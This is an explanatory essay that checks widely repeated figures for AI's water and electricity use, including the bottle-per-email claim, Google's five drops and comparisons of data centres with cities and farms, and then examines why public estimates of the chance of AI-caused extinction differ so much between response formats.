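FlowingData's *Energy used to generate an email with AI* (2024) summarised the Post's article as one bottle of water per email "for cooling data centers". At the Riverside paper's rates, cooling accounts for only about 77 of the 519 mL. Masley says the Post made clear that much of the water was used off site, but that many people saw only the graphic.

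The headline of Crouse (2024), *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, didn't name the model, although the article specified GPT-4. A Tom's Hardware headline, also on Masley's list, gave "up to 3 bottles" for 100 words. The method gives about the same figure for Washington State, so reservoir evaporation probably explains most of the extra two bottles.

News outlets also multiplied the figure. Thier (2025), in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT*, wrote that one email a week would use 27 litres in a year. The article repeated the Post's calculation that if one in ten US residents, "16 million people", did this, the total would exceed 435 million litres. The multiplication is right, but a tenth of US residents is about 34 million people, so the calculation must have used a narrower population. Any error in the 519 mL figure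 also carries over into the total. Fortune first published the story in September 2024 and used the wildfire headline for the January 2025 version, although the article doesn't discuss the fires.

A handout from Indiana University shows how much the claim could change as it was repeated. *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence* says that "a single conversation with ChatGPT" uses about 16.9 ounces of water, or one plastic bottle, but doesn't specify the model, location or length of the conversation. The surrounding text discusses cooling without mentioning that most of the water evaporates at power plants. The handout also says that GPT-4 uses a bottle to write one 100-word email. Both figures can be true of the same model only if a conversation consists of one short message.

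The claim that a conversation uses a bottle of water is older than the email version, since Verasight's 2023 poll already used it. It probably began as a loose description of the 20 to 50 questions in the university's announcement. A bottle per conversation fairly summarizes the GPT-3 estimate for a conversation of 30 questions, but it is about 15 times too high for a conversation of two.

The handout's worldwide figure has a similar problem. It puts ChatGPT's daily water use at 39.16 million gallons, or about 300 million bottles. If ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day and each used 1 mL, roughly the amount for Google's median prompt including the water used by power plants, the total would be about 0.26 million gallons.

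The Riverside paper's American average is 16.9 millilitres of water per response, and a half-litre bottle happens to hold 16.9 fluid ounces. Anyone who copied the paper's figure but wrote ounces instead of millilitres would report that one response uses a whole bottle. There is no evidence that the claim began this way.

### Five drops and a bottle

Google's figure of 0.26 mL, or five drops, for the median Gemini text prompt is about 2,000 times smaller than the Post's. The two figures differ in several ways:

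| | Post's bottle | Google's five drops | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Data centre and power plants | Data centre only | About 3.9 times |
| Location and cooling | Average American data centre | Average of Google's data centres for AI | About 0.9 times, so it narrows the gap slightly |
| Model and its energy use | GPT-4, estimated at 140 Wh | Median across Gemini's models, measured at 0.24 Wh | About 580 times, including any effect of length |
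| Prompt length | A 100-word email | Not published | Unknown |

The three factors multiply to a gap of about 2,000 times (3.9 × 0.9 × 580). The boundary factor, 3.9, is Google's figure with power-plant water included, about 1 mL, divided by the published 0.26 mL. The location factor, 0.9, is below 1 because Google's cooling uses about twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as the Microsoft average in the Riverside paper. An email written in Washington State or Ireland would give a different result.

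Length probably doesn't explain why the bottle estimate is larger, because 100 words is a short answer. Energy is by far the largest factor, and it combines a real difference between models with a probable overestimate. If GPT-4 needed 0.8 to 3.9 Wh, it used 3 to 16 times as much as Google's median prompt, and the remaining 36- to 180-fold difference is error. But the real difference between models could be larger. Google's median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, and if GPT-4 used that much, the error is about 18-fold.

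The dispute over Google's five-drops figure is about which water to count, which is one of the smaller factors. Ren objected in The Verge that Google left out the water used by power plants and compared its on-site figure with his team's total. Masley, who defends Google on most points, concedes that the comparison was flawed in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, and adds that Google treated 50 mL, the top of the Riverside range, as typical.

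The Riverside average for GPT-3 is about 8 times Google's figure when both count only water used on site (2.2 mL against 0.26 mL), and about 17 times when both count total water use (16.9 mL against 1 mL). Elsworth and colleagues were therefore right that their prompt used much less water than earlier estimates suggested, but "orders of magnitude" overstated the difference from the Riverside estimate.

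Masley criticizes The Verge for dwelling on the water missing from Google's figure without giving the amount. He calculates a total of 1.6 mL, or 32 drops. His total is larger than 1 mL because he rounds the energy up to 0.3 Wh and uses a higher rate for power plants than the Riverside paper does. Either way, the total is several times Google's figure but still tiny. A reader who learned only that experts called five drops misleading might have imagined an amount much closer to a bottle.

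Leaving out the water used at power plants still matters, because a company can reduce its on-site water use by using more electricity. Li and colleagues note that dry coolers evaporate no water at the data centre but typically need more energy, which can increase the water used at power plants. Google says that all its new data centres in areas of high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation, and it expects their on-site water use to approach zero. The five-drop figure could therefore fall to nearly zero without any reduction in water use at power plants. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes an analysis of 472 large American sites that attributes roughly three-quarters of their water use to electricity generation.

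Average power-plant rates may be too high for a company that buys renewable energy, which is one argument on Google's side. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a company's water footprint can be lower under an accounting method that credits these purchases. Google uses that kind of method for its carbon figures but published no equivalent for water.

Altman gave a similar water figure for an average ChatGPT query, about 0.3 mL. Dividing that by his energy figure of 0.34 Wh gives about 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. This is close to Google's rate for on-site cooling, so his figure probably also leaves out the water used by power plants.

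### Water per dollar

In November 2026 Enverus, an energy analytics company, compared AI with other purchases by the water that each dollar buys. Haubert (2026), in *EIR Finds AI Inference Uses 1.9 Gallons of Water per $25*, announced the results. Inference means running a model to answer requests, as opposed to training it. Sinclair (2026), in *Put Down that Latte*, reproduced the main figures:

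| $25 a month spent on | Water consumed (US gallons) |
|---|---|
| AI inference | 1.9 |
| Household electricity from natural gas | 31 |
| Almond milk | 308 |
| Public golf course fees | 679 |

The AI figure includes water used by power plants, which makes up about 90% of it, so it avoids the main objection to Google's five drops. It is also plausible. It equals 7.2 litres a month, enough for about 7,000 of Google's median prompts with power plants included, 480 prompts at Ren's 15 mL each, or 14 emails at the Post's figure.

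Water use per dollar is a strange measure because it depends on prices. If an AI company doubled its prices and people used its products just as much, its water use per dollar would halve, but its total water use wouldn't change. The comparison also has no figure for people who use free chatbots, since they spend nothing.

Nearly all of AI's water use comes from generating electricity, yet a dollar spent on household electricity uses 16 times as much water as a dollar spent on AI. This must be mainly because most of the money spent on AI pays for other things, such as chips and staff. If data centres used the same electricity at the same price as households, only about $1.40 of the $25 would go on power. The comparison therefore reflects AI's price as much as its water use.

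Enverus's other comparison depends less on price. Enverus calculates that skipping one almond latte saves more water than $100 of AI inference uses, which is useful to someone choosing between the two. But the AI figure excludes training and chip manufacture, while most of the water used to make almond milk presumably goes into growing the almonds, so the two figures may not cover comparable stages of production.

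Enverus sells services to data-centre developers, utilities, and oil and gas companies, as Haubert's page shows. Sinclair, a climate communicator, discloses these interests and still finds the numbers compelling. The interests don't make the arithmetic wrong, but Enverus chose the denominator and the benchmarks, and those choices make AI's water use look small. Calgary Dispatch's *New energy research challenges assumptions about AI water use* (2026) also notes that the findings don't show whether local infrastructure can cope.

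### Why people remember the bottle

A half-litre bottle meets nearly all of Hullman and colleagues' criteria for a good benchmark. It is concrete, countable and standard in size, and people handle one often enough to know how much it holds. A comparison of one bottle per email requires no arithmetic. The corrected figures have no such convenient object, since few people can picture 15 mL.

A bottle also suggests drinking water, and the Riverside researchers encouraged that association by writing that GPT-3 needs to "drink" one. People may therefore compare an email's water use with what they drink. At a bottle each, four emails would use about two litres, roughly what one person drinks in a day. But Masley puts the average American's daily water footprint, including food and energy, at 1,600 litres, and even the uncorrected two litres is about 0.13% of that.

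The bottle comparison makes the error hard to notice, because hardly anyone knows how much water a computer should use. Expressed as electricity, the same estimate is 140 Wh, enough to run a 100-watt television for 84 minutes. More people might have doubted that writing a 100-word email takes as much electricity as watching a film.

No experiment has tested why this particular claim spread. But the Riverside paper also used a bottle as its comparison, and people forgot how many responses the bottle was supposed to cover. Yamagishi's volunteers made a similar mistake when they judged causes of death by the number of deaths and neglected how many people those deaths were out of.

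## Data centres compared with cities, countries and farms

Industry-wide totals for data centres need a benchmark even more than figures for a single prompt do, because hardly anyone can picture a trillion gallons of water. Writers usually choose a city, a country, a number of households or another industry. Readers recognise these benchmarks but often don't know how much they consume. Most know that Japan is a large country, for example, but not how much electricity it uses.

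### One electricity total, several sizes

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA, or International Energy Agency, is an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, and it expects the figure to reach 950 TWh in 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, as IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports. From these figures a writer can make several accurate statements:

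| Data centres in 2025 used | How to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1.7% of the world's electricity | 485 ÷ 28,600 |
| 55 gigawatts of constant power | 485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours |
| As much as 55 million households | 1 kilowatt per household |
| As much as 47 million American households | 28 kWh per household per day |
| 8.5% of the year's growth in electricity use | Share of the total × 17% ÷ 3% |

The household figures differ because households use different amounts of electricity. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) repeats an IEA comparison in which a 100 MW data centre uses as much power as 100,000 households, or one kilowatt each. The average American home uses a little more than that, and homes in poorer countries use much less, so the same data centre could use as much power as far more homes there.

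The same article quotes the IEA's best-known country comparison, that data centres in 2030 will use slightly more electricity than Japan does today. The IEA also describes this forecast as about 3% of world electricity demand. Both descriptions are fair, though the first sounds enormous and the second sounds modest. But the article also wrongly says that data centres will use about 3% of the world's *energy*, most of which is not used as electricity. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use, so the total is about 430 exajoules. The forecast of 950 TWh is 3.4 exajoules, or 0.8% of that.

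Shares of growth are larger than shares of the total whenever an industry grows faster than average:

share of growth = share of total × (industry's growth rate ÷ overall growth rate)

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Their use then grew by 17% while the total grew by 3%, so they accounted for about 8.5% of the growth. *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use* reports that they made up half of the growth in the United States in 2025. People planning power stations need to know that, but a reader could easily conclude that data centres use half of American electricity, when their share is closer to a twentieth.

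The standard American estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research centre. LBNL put data centres at 4.4% of national electricity use in 2023 and projected a share of 6.7% to 12% in 2028. The Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* (2025) gives 4.4% as the current share and mentions only the top of the projected range, 12%.

### How much of it is AI

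All of these totals include video streaming, office software and online banking. The IEA doesn't give AI's share directly, but its forecasts imply one. In slides for an energy conference, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows electricity use tripling between 2025 and 2030 at data centres built for AI and rising by 40% at the others. If AI centres used *x* TWh in 2025, then

3*x* + 1.4 × (485 − *x*) = 950

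which makes *x* about 170 TWh, or 35% of the total. By 2030 the share would be just over half.

This estimate is rough. Conventional data centres also run some AI, and the IEA's category of AI-focused centres may be broader than other people's. Electricity use in that category grew by 50% in 2025, which implies about 113 TWh in 2024. Epoch AI cited an estimate of only 11 TWh for AI data centres in the United States that year. The United States has too many of the world's AI data centres for geography to explain a tenfold gap, so the two estimates must be based on different definitions of an AI data centre.

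Even so, counting a third of the industry as AI is more accurate than counting all of it. Ren (2026), in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, described American data centres as "almost entirely driven by AI" when giving LBNL's projection for 2028. That fairly describes why electricity use is rising, since the IEA forecasts that AI centres will account for nearly three-quarters of the worldwide growth to 2030. But it would considerably overstate AI's share of total use.

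### National water figures

LBNL estimates that American data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed another 211 billion. The total is about 228 billion gallons, or 0.86 billion cubic metres. ITIF, a Washington think tank that focuses on technology policy, puts that at less than 1% of American water consumption in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026).

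Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) cites projections that on-site water use will reach 60 to 110 billion gallons by 2030, roughly three to six times the 2023 amount. The figure for water used at power plants is less certain because it depends on which plants an analyst assigns to a data centre. ITIF points out that LBNL left out data centres' own generators and their contracts to buy power from particular suppliers. Including gas generators would probably raise the total, while crediting wind and solar purchases would lower it.

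Few companies publish figures that could settle this. Latitude Media's *data centers hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* reports that Meta is the only one of the largest operators to disclose the water used to generate its electricity. In 2024 that was more than 20 times what its data centres consumed directly, compared with LBNL's national ratio of 12. Government data are also limited. Trygve M. (2026), in *Analyst Notes* for the statistics site USAFacts, describes a little federal data and some local information on individual projects, none of it centralised.

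### A data centre and a Chilean town

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI and its industry, overstated a data centre's projected water use relative to a town's by a factor of 1,000. Hao wrote that the data centre, which Google planned to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than 1,000 times as much water as the town's whole population of about 88,000. The town's figure was in cubic metres, each equal to 1,000 litres, but went into the comparison as litres. Hao later acknowledged the error.

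A reader could have caught this without knowing anything about Chile. If each resident uses 150 litres a day, the town uses about 13 million litres a day, and a thousand times that is 13 billion. At that rate, the site would use as much water in five days as every data centre in the United States consumed on site in 2023. Per-person figures are useful for this kind of check because most people have some idea of how much water a person uses in a day, but not of how much a town uses in a year.

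With the units corrected, the data centre could have used roughly as much water as the town. That is plausible for a large site, and it could be a serious problem in a dry region. Someone who heard only that the claim was wrong by a factor of a thousand might mistakenly conclude that the site would have used a trivial amount.

### Seven states and California's cities

In September 2026 the technology site TechRadar published a comparison that is harder to judge. *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) said in its headline that those data centres reportedly used more water than all the cities in California. The page's description gave a figure of 10.4 million acre-feet (about 12.8 billion cubic metres) and used the word "consume".

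The number comes from *Water Behind the Watts*, published on 25 August by Ceres, an American non-profit that works with investors on sustainability. Ceres estimated that generating electricity for data centres in Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona takes about 3.4 trillion gallons of fresh water a year, or 12 times what Los Angeles, Phoenix and Washington, D.C. use combined. The comparison with California's cities came from Bloomberg Law, according to a summary by the Water Education Foundation. It used the state's average urban demand, which California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in 2021 as 8 million acre-feet a year.

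The arithmetic is right, since 3.4 trillion gallons is 10.4 million acre-feet, which is more than 8 million. But the total is about 16 times LBNL's 211 billion gallons for power plants, even though LBNL covered the whole country and these seven states have only about half of the country's data centres. A year's growth can't explain a gap that large.

The main reason is that LBNL measured water consumption while Ceres mostly measured withdrawals, and power plants return most of the water they withdraw. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes the Ceres figures as withdrawals throughout.

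A figure for Texas confirms that the total can't be consumption. Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026) reports that an analysis by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, found that the state's gas, coal and nuclear plants consumed 116 billion gallons in 2024 to supply all their customers. Excluding California, the Ceres total averages over 300 billion gallons per state for data centres alone. Texas was below average, but the other states' power plants would have to be extraordinarily wasteful to evaporate that much water for one industry.

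The figure seems high even for withdrawals. Li and colleagues cite an American average of 43.8 litres withdrawn per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 3.4 trillion gallons would correspond to 294 TWh of electricity, while all American data centres together used about 176 TWh in 2023.

Hydropower probably accounts for much of the excess. Trellis reports that California had almost 1.4 trillion gallons of the total, the most of any state, because it relied most on hydropower. Reports differ on what happens to this water. ESG Dive attributes California's figure to evaporation from reservoirs, which can be large. A summary of the TechRadar story by Mark (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, says the count includes water that hydropower plants return to the river immediately.

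Mark's explanation is much more plausible. California's 1.4 trillion gallons is 4.3 million acre-feet. Even if data centres used a tenth of the state's electricity, the same method would assign 43 million acre-feet to electricity as a whole, more than five times what all of California's cities use. Reservoirs lose far less than that to evaporation, so most of it must be water that passed through turbines and continued downstream. The U.S. Geological Survey doesn't normally count such water as withdrawn.

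The 130% figure is far too high, though Mark concludes only that it "might be a bit overstated". LBNL's figure for data centres' water consumption nationwide, including on-site cooling, is about 0.7 million acre-feet, or 9% of California's urban demand. This comparison is also imperfect, because cities return some of their water through sewers. If both figures were for consumption, the data centres' share would be somewhat above 9% but still far below 130%.

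Withdrawals can matter, because a power plant that needs a river's flow may have to shut down in a drought, even if it returns nearly every gallon. Ceres found that about two-thirds of the plants that use water were in places with medium-high to extremely high water stress, which matters to anyone who relies on them for power. But a reader who sees total withdrawals next to a city's water use will naturally imagine water that the city can no longer have.

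The estimate itself is also uncertain. According to Latitude Media, only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants in the study reported their water use, and Ceres estimated the rest from standard rates for each type of plant. It then assigned water to data centres according to their share of each state's electricity, although power often crosses state lines. Kirsten James, Ceres's water programme director, said the analysis wasn't a precise science but showed the scale "at least directionally". That seems enough to support the finding that power plants use more water than cooling systems do, but not a comparison with cities that depends on the exact total.

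Even careful trade coverage can introduce new errors. Latitude Media reports that the total could rise *to* 4–8 trillion gallons by 2030, while ESG Dive writes that it could rise *by* 4.1–7.6 trillion, which would bring it to 7.5–11 trillion.

### A British shortfall

The Government Digital Sustainability Alliance reported that Britain was on track for a massive shortfall in water supply. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) checked the dataset the alliance had used and concluded that the data suggested otherwise.

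Shortfalls are especially easy to get wrong because they are small differences between large numbers, so a small error in forecast demand can cause a large error in the forecast shortfall. If a region can supply 100 units of water and forecast demand is 103, the forecast shortfall is 3 units. If that demand forecast is 3% too high, there is no shortfall. If it is 3% too low, the shortfall is about 6 units, double the forecast.

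Homes, farms and leaking pipes also contribute to a national water shortfall, so attributing all of it to data centres would exaggerate their role even if the forecast were correct. Computer Weekly's finding is a good reason not to repeat the alliance's claim, but it doesn't show that every British town has enough water for a new data centre.

### Farms and lawns

Technology companies reply to such figures with benchmarks that make data centres look small. Latitude Media cites as examples Arizona's alfalfa farmers, who use about 423 billion gallons of water a year, and American lawns, which use 3.2 trillion. Arizona's alfalfa farmers use nearly twice LBNL's total for all American data centres and the power plants that supply them.

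Whether lawns make data centres look small depends on which data-centre figure a writer uses:

| Water for data centres | Gallons a year | As a share of water for US lawns |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed on site (LBNL) | 17.4 billion | 0.5% |
| Consumed on site and at power plants (LBNL) | 228 billion | 7% |
| Withdrawn for electricity in seven states (Ceres) | 3.4 trillion | 106% |

A company could choose the top row, and a campaigner could choose the bottom one. The middle row is the most informative because much of the water people put on lawns is consumed, either by evaporating or by passing through the grass.

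An advocate for eating less meat has calculated that, in the United States, animal farming uses about 130 times as much water as all data centres, on assumptions chosen to favour farming. The advocate also estimates that animal farming accounts for more than 40% of American water use, which would put data centres at about 0.3%. That fits ITIF's "less than 1 percent", so the ratio is plausible, though counting rain and irrigation differently would change it.

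The same advocate hand-coded 400 stories about water and industry from nine large American and British newspapers. About a third of those on AI presented it as a threat to water, compared with one in twenty of those on animal farming. The exact proportions are somewhat uncertain, because the work was meant to help animal advocates publicise their own facts and the coder had to judge which stories presented an industry as a threat. But the gap is wide enough that the difference in coverage is probably real.

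The newspapers weren't necessarily biased. Journalists report on change, so a proposed data centre is more newsworthy than a cattle ranch that has operated since 1950. But someone who learns about water use mainly from the news could reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that AI uses more water than meat production does.

A reader commenting on Masley's blog rejected the comparison with farming, arguing that people need food but don't need generative AI, and suggested comparing AI with other technologies instead. This is a reasonable point about which uses of water are worthwhile, but it doesn't change how much water each industry uses. It is also a stronger objection to comparisons with staple crops than to comparisons with lawns or golf courses.

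### Why a town needs different numbers

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centres and public water systems, notes, "There is no 'national reservoir' that data centers can tap into." Water is heavy and expensive to move, so a farm in another state can use a thousand times as much as a data centre without affecting the water supply in the data centre's town.

Comparing a data centre's water use with that of farms is useful for deciding where to save water, as long as both draw on the same source and the farmers are willing, or can be paid, to use less. Suppose an aquifer can supply 10 million gallons a day without falling, and farms take 7 million and homes take 2.5 million. Although a data centre that takes 1 million would use only a seventh as much as the farms, it would push the total to 10.5 million, and the aquifer would begin to fall. The farms could prevent this by cutting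 their use by about 7%.

Even that solution may not work if the problem is the treatment plant and pipes instead of the aquifer. The Water Foundation says that municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* finds that most of it is drinking water, and that demand is concentrated on the hottest days of the year. A large site with evaporative cooling can need more than a million gallons on such a day, and some planned sites may need as much as 8 million. American homes use roughly 80 gallons per person a day, so 8 million gallons would supply 100,000 people.

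An annual total hides a site's peak demand. A site that uses 4 million gallons of water a day in July and very little during the rest of the year averages about a third of a million gallons a day. The town might seem to have plenty of capacity based on that average, even though its treatment plant couldn't cope in July. The most useful benchmark for the town is the site's peak demand as a share of the town's spare capacity on that day, followed by the site's annual consumption as a share of what the local source can sustain.

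Since 2022, two-thirds of new American data-centre construction has been in areas that already had high water stress, according to the Water Foundation. Next 10's *Data Centers Expanding into Water-Stressed, Vulnerable Communities Across California* describes the industry's spread from cities into towns where water is already short and residents are more vulnerable. AI has grown so fast that many of these towns are probably assessing their first large data centre.

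Local figures can be wrong too. ESG Dive reports a Ceres estimate that data-centre growth could increase water stress in Phoenix by as much as 32%. A local expert told the Phoenix New Times that Ceres's figures might be overstated, partly because utilities are moving to power sources that need less water and Arizona has heavily regulated groundwater around the city since 1980. Ceres replied that it had acknowledged the efficiency improvements, and that one company's innovations may not be enough if many data centres draw on the same source. Both could be right, since the outcome depends on how many data centres open and how quickly the utilities change. People in Phoenix can still check such an estimate against their utility's plans, which they can't do with a national total.

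### Efficiency and who pays

Some critics think better water figures would not address the main problem. In *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring*, published in Water Alternatives, Sameer Shah argues that studies of how much water data centres use encourage people to treat the issue as a technical problem with a technical solution, and to overlook who the water is for and who decides. Shah suspects that efficiency gains could speed up construction by giving companies an answer to local opposition.

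Shah's example is a June 2026 remark by Microsoft's chief executive that a state-of-the-art data centre uses about as much water in a year as a single restaurant. That may be true of on-site cooling, because newer systems recirculate their water, but it can't be true once the water used to generate the electricity is included. At the American average of 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, supplying a data centre with a constant 100 MW would consume about 7.4 million litres a day, far more than any restaurant uses.

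But Shah's main objection would stand even if Microsoft had counted everything, because greater efficiency doesn't guarantee lower total use of water or energy. A commenter on Masley's blog made a related complaint about per-prompt figures, comparing them to the "carbon footprint" that the oil company BP promoted, which drew attention to individuals' choices and away from the company's own.

A data centre's efficiency also doesn't show who pays for the water system that serves it. The Water Foundation warns that residents, instead of the developer, can end up paying to expand a municipal system for a data centre. If a town of 10,000 households spent $50 million on a larger treatment plant to serve one site on hot days, and the developer contributed nothing, each household would pay $5,000. They would pay the same amount even if the site were the most efficient in the country and used less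 water in a year than a nearby farm.

Shah's suggestion that lower water use may not reduce opposition "even marginally" is less convincing. A cooling system that uses less water probably won't change the minds of people who oppose a data centre because of inequality or the effects of AI on society, but it might for someone worried about a well running dry. People in the first group also don't need an inflated water figure, since they would object just as strongly if the site used no water.

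## The public's odds of AI extinction, 2% or 1 in 30 million

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause human extinction the way a town can meter a data centre's water. The only numbers available are people's estimates, which can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked a group of college graduates to estimate this chance in two ways, and their typical answers differed by a factor of 600,000.

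The survey accompanied the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants gave their first estimates privately and then debated in teams, with cash prizes for the explanations their teammates found most useful. Some questions concerned extinction, meaning the end or near-end of the species, and others concerned catastrophes that would kill at least 10% of humanity within five years.

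### Two answers from the same people

In the public survey, 912 college graduates answered similar questions in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The researchers then gave the same sample a different version of the question. It began with ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

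| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. A government that weighed costs against expected deaths could justify enormous spending on AI safety using the first estimate, but almost none using the second.

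People were much more consistent about how the risk from AI compared with the risk from all causes. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage version and 50% in the other. A ratio of medians can hide a lot of variation between individuals, but it suggests that people had some idea of AI's share of the risk and little idea of how large the risk was.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the survey in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When he saw the percentages, Karger first wondered whether the tournament had taught the researchers anything, because the public's 2% for AI fell between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. But the same people's 1-in-X answers were far below both groups' estimates, which makes that agreement much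 less impressive.

### Why the answers might differ

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards whatever numbers a person has in mind. People mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as a candidate winning an election, and long odds used for lotteries. Being asked for a percentage may therefore make them think of numbers from 1 to 99. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research suggesting that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

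However, many people in this survey gave tiny percentages. The median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, so at least half of them gave that figure or a lower one. They may have done so only because their number for 2030 had to be smaller than their number for 2100, but the format didn't confine them to whole percentages.

Rounding is another possible explanation. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in 30 million would have to write 0.0000033%, and few people would bother to count the zeros. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for chances below 1% because percentages then need decimals. But a person who rounded such a small chance to a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%. Since the median was 2%, at least half the sample gave an answer that rounding alone can't explain.

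The 1-in-X version has the opposite problem, because no value of X makes the chance zero. Someone who would have typed 0% has to make up a huge number instead. Even among tournament participants, seven out of 163 put the chance of AI extinction at exactly zero, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024).

The examples could also have acted as anchors. The new medians were close to the odds of a newborn becoming president, 1.5 times lower for extinction from any cause and three times lower for extinction by AI. Karger's team later repeated the survey without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger wasn't sure whether these people were bad at judging small probabilities or were using the lowest number available to say that the risk is very low.

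Under the second interpretation, many people have no particular number in mind. They believe that extinction is very unlikely, and when a researcher asks for a number, they look for one that seems to mean "very unlikely" in that format. They may choose 2% when answering in percentages, but after seeing a list of rare events, they would naturally choose odds close to those of the rarest one. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing extinction at about 15%. Many people who worry about AI would consider 15% very pessimistic.

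Another question in the survey supports this explanation. The public's median answer for when humanity would become extinct was the year 2500. If that is the date by which extinction becomes more likely than not, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%. At a constant yearly risk, a 1 in 15 million chance by 2100 would put that date about 800 million years away. The two answers are consistent only if the risk grows enormously after 2100.

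The year 2500 therefore fits 5% much better than it fits 1 in 15 million. But 2500 is also a convenient number, and hardly anyone would think of writing "the year 800 million", so this doesn't make 5% the public's real opinion. More likely, people had a vague belief and gave a different number for it on each question. That is probably also why anchoring had such a large effect, since people with a firm estimate could have converted it from one format to the other.

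### Reading a large X and writing one

These results may seem to contradict the finding that people judge a risk to be higher when they read it as "1 in X", since one might expect that format to produce larger estimates too.

Asking people for odds of "1 in X" should produce smaller estimates than asking for a percentage. To someone who thinks the danger from AI is negligible, "0.1%" might look negligible but "1 in 1,000" might look like a real threat, although they are equal. To give odds that look as small as 0.1%, that person has to choose a larger X, perhaps 100,000.

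The way people type their answers may also matter. In the 1-in-X format, each extra zero makes the chance ten times smaller, so it is easy to go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 by adding three zeros. Going from 0.1% to 0.0001% also takes three zeros, but they come after a decimal point, where many people lose track of what they mean.

This explains the direction of the change but not its size. The experiments on reading odds mostly used much larger risks, and none suggests that changing the format alone would shift an estimate by a factor of several hundred thousand.

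### Lower answers for avalanches

In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) varied the response format without adding examples. They asked people who use Scotland's avalanche forecasts how likely a person crossing a large, steep snow slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each of the five official danger levels. About 320 people answered, each in one randomly assigned format: a percentage, a number of slopes out of 100, or a number of days out of 100.

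At the lowest danger level, answers in both frequency formats were lower than percentage answers. At the next level, only answers in days were clearly lower, and at the top three levels the format made no significant difference.

The researchers also asked what the words "possible", "likely" and "very likely" mean in an avalanche forecast. People who answered with a number of slopes out of 100 averaged 28, 50 and 72. Everyone else, who gave either a percentage or a degree of certainty from 0 to 100, averaged about 39, 64 and 83, as calculated from the reported averages. Of the people answering in slopes, 54% took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less, compared with 18% of those answering in percentages.

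Ebert and colleagues suggest that people using a frequency first picture an avalanche and then consider how often one would happen across a hundred slopes, which makes it seem rarer. The same would apply to a "1 in X" question about extinction, although a hundred versions of this century are harder to imagine than a hundred slopes.

The study is good evidence that response format matters and that frequencies can produce lower answers. But these average answers differed by a factor of about 1.4 at most. Larger differences were hard to detect because participants could give only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so no two answers above zero could differ by more than a factor of 100. Both frequency formats also had a fixed denominator, whereas people answering "1 in X" can make the denominator as large as they like.

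The lower answers were also closer to the truth, though still much too high. At the middle danger level, the median answer was 50%, but Ebert and colleagues cite an analysis that puts a reasonable upper limit at about 1%. Their own rough calculation puts the average chance per slope, across all danger levels, at about 1 in 1,000. Nobody can make the same check for AI extinction, so these results don't show that 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth than 2%.

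### Separating the format from the examples

The extinction survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much either contributed. Of the four possible combinations, it tested two:

| Response format | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Not tested |
| 1 in X | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

The same people also answered both versions, always in the same order. Some may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

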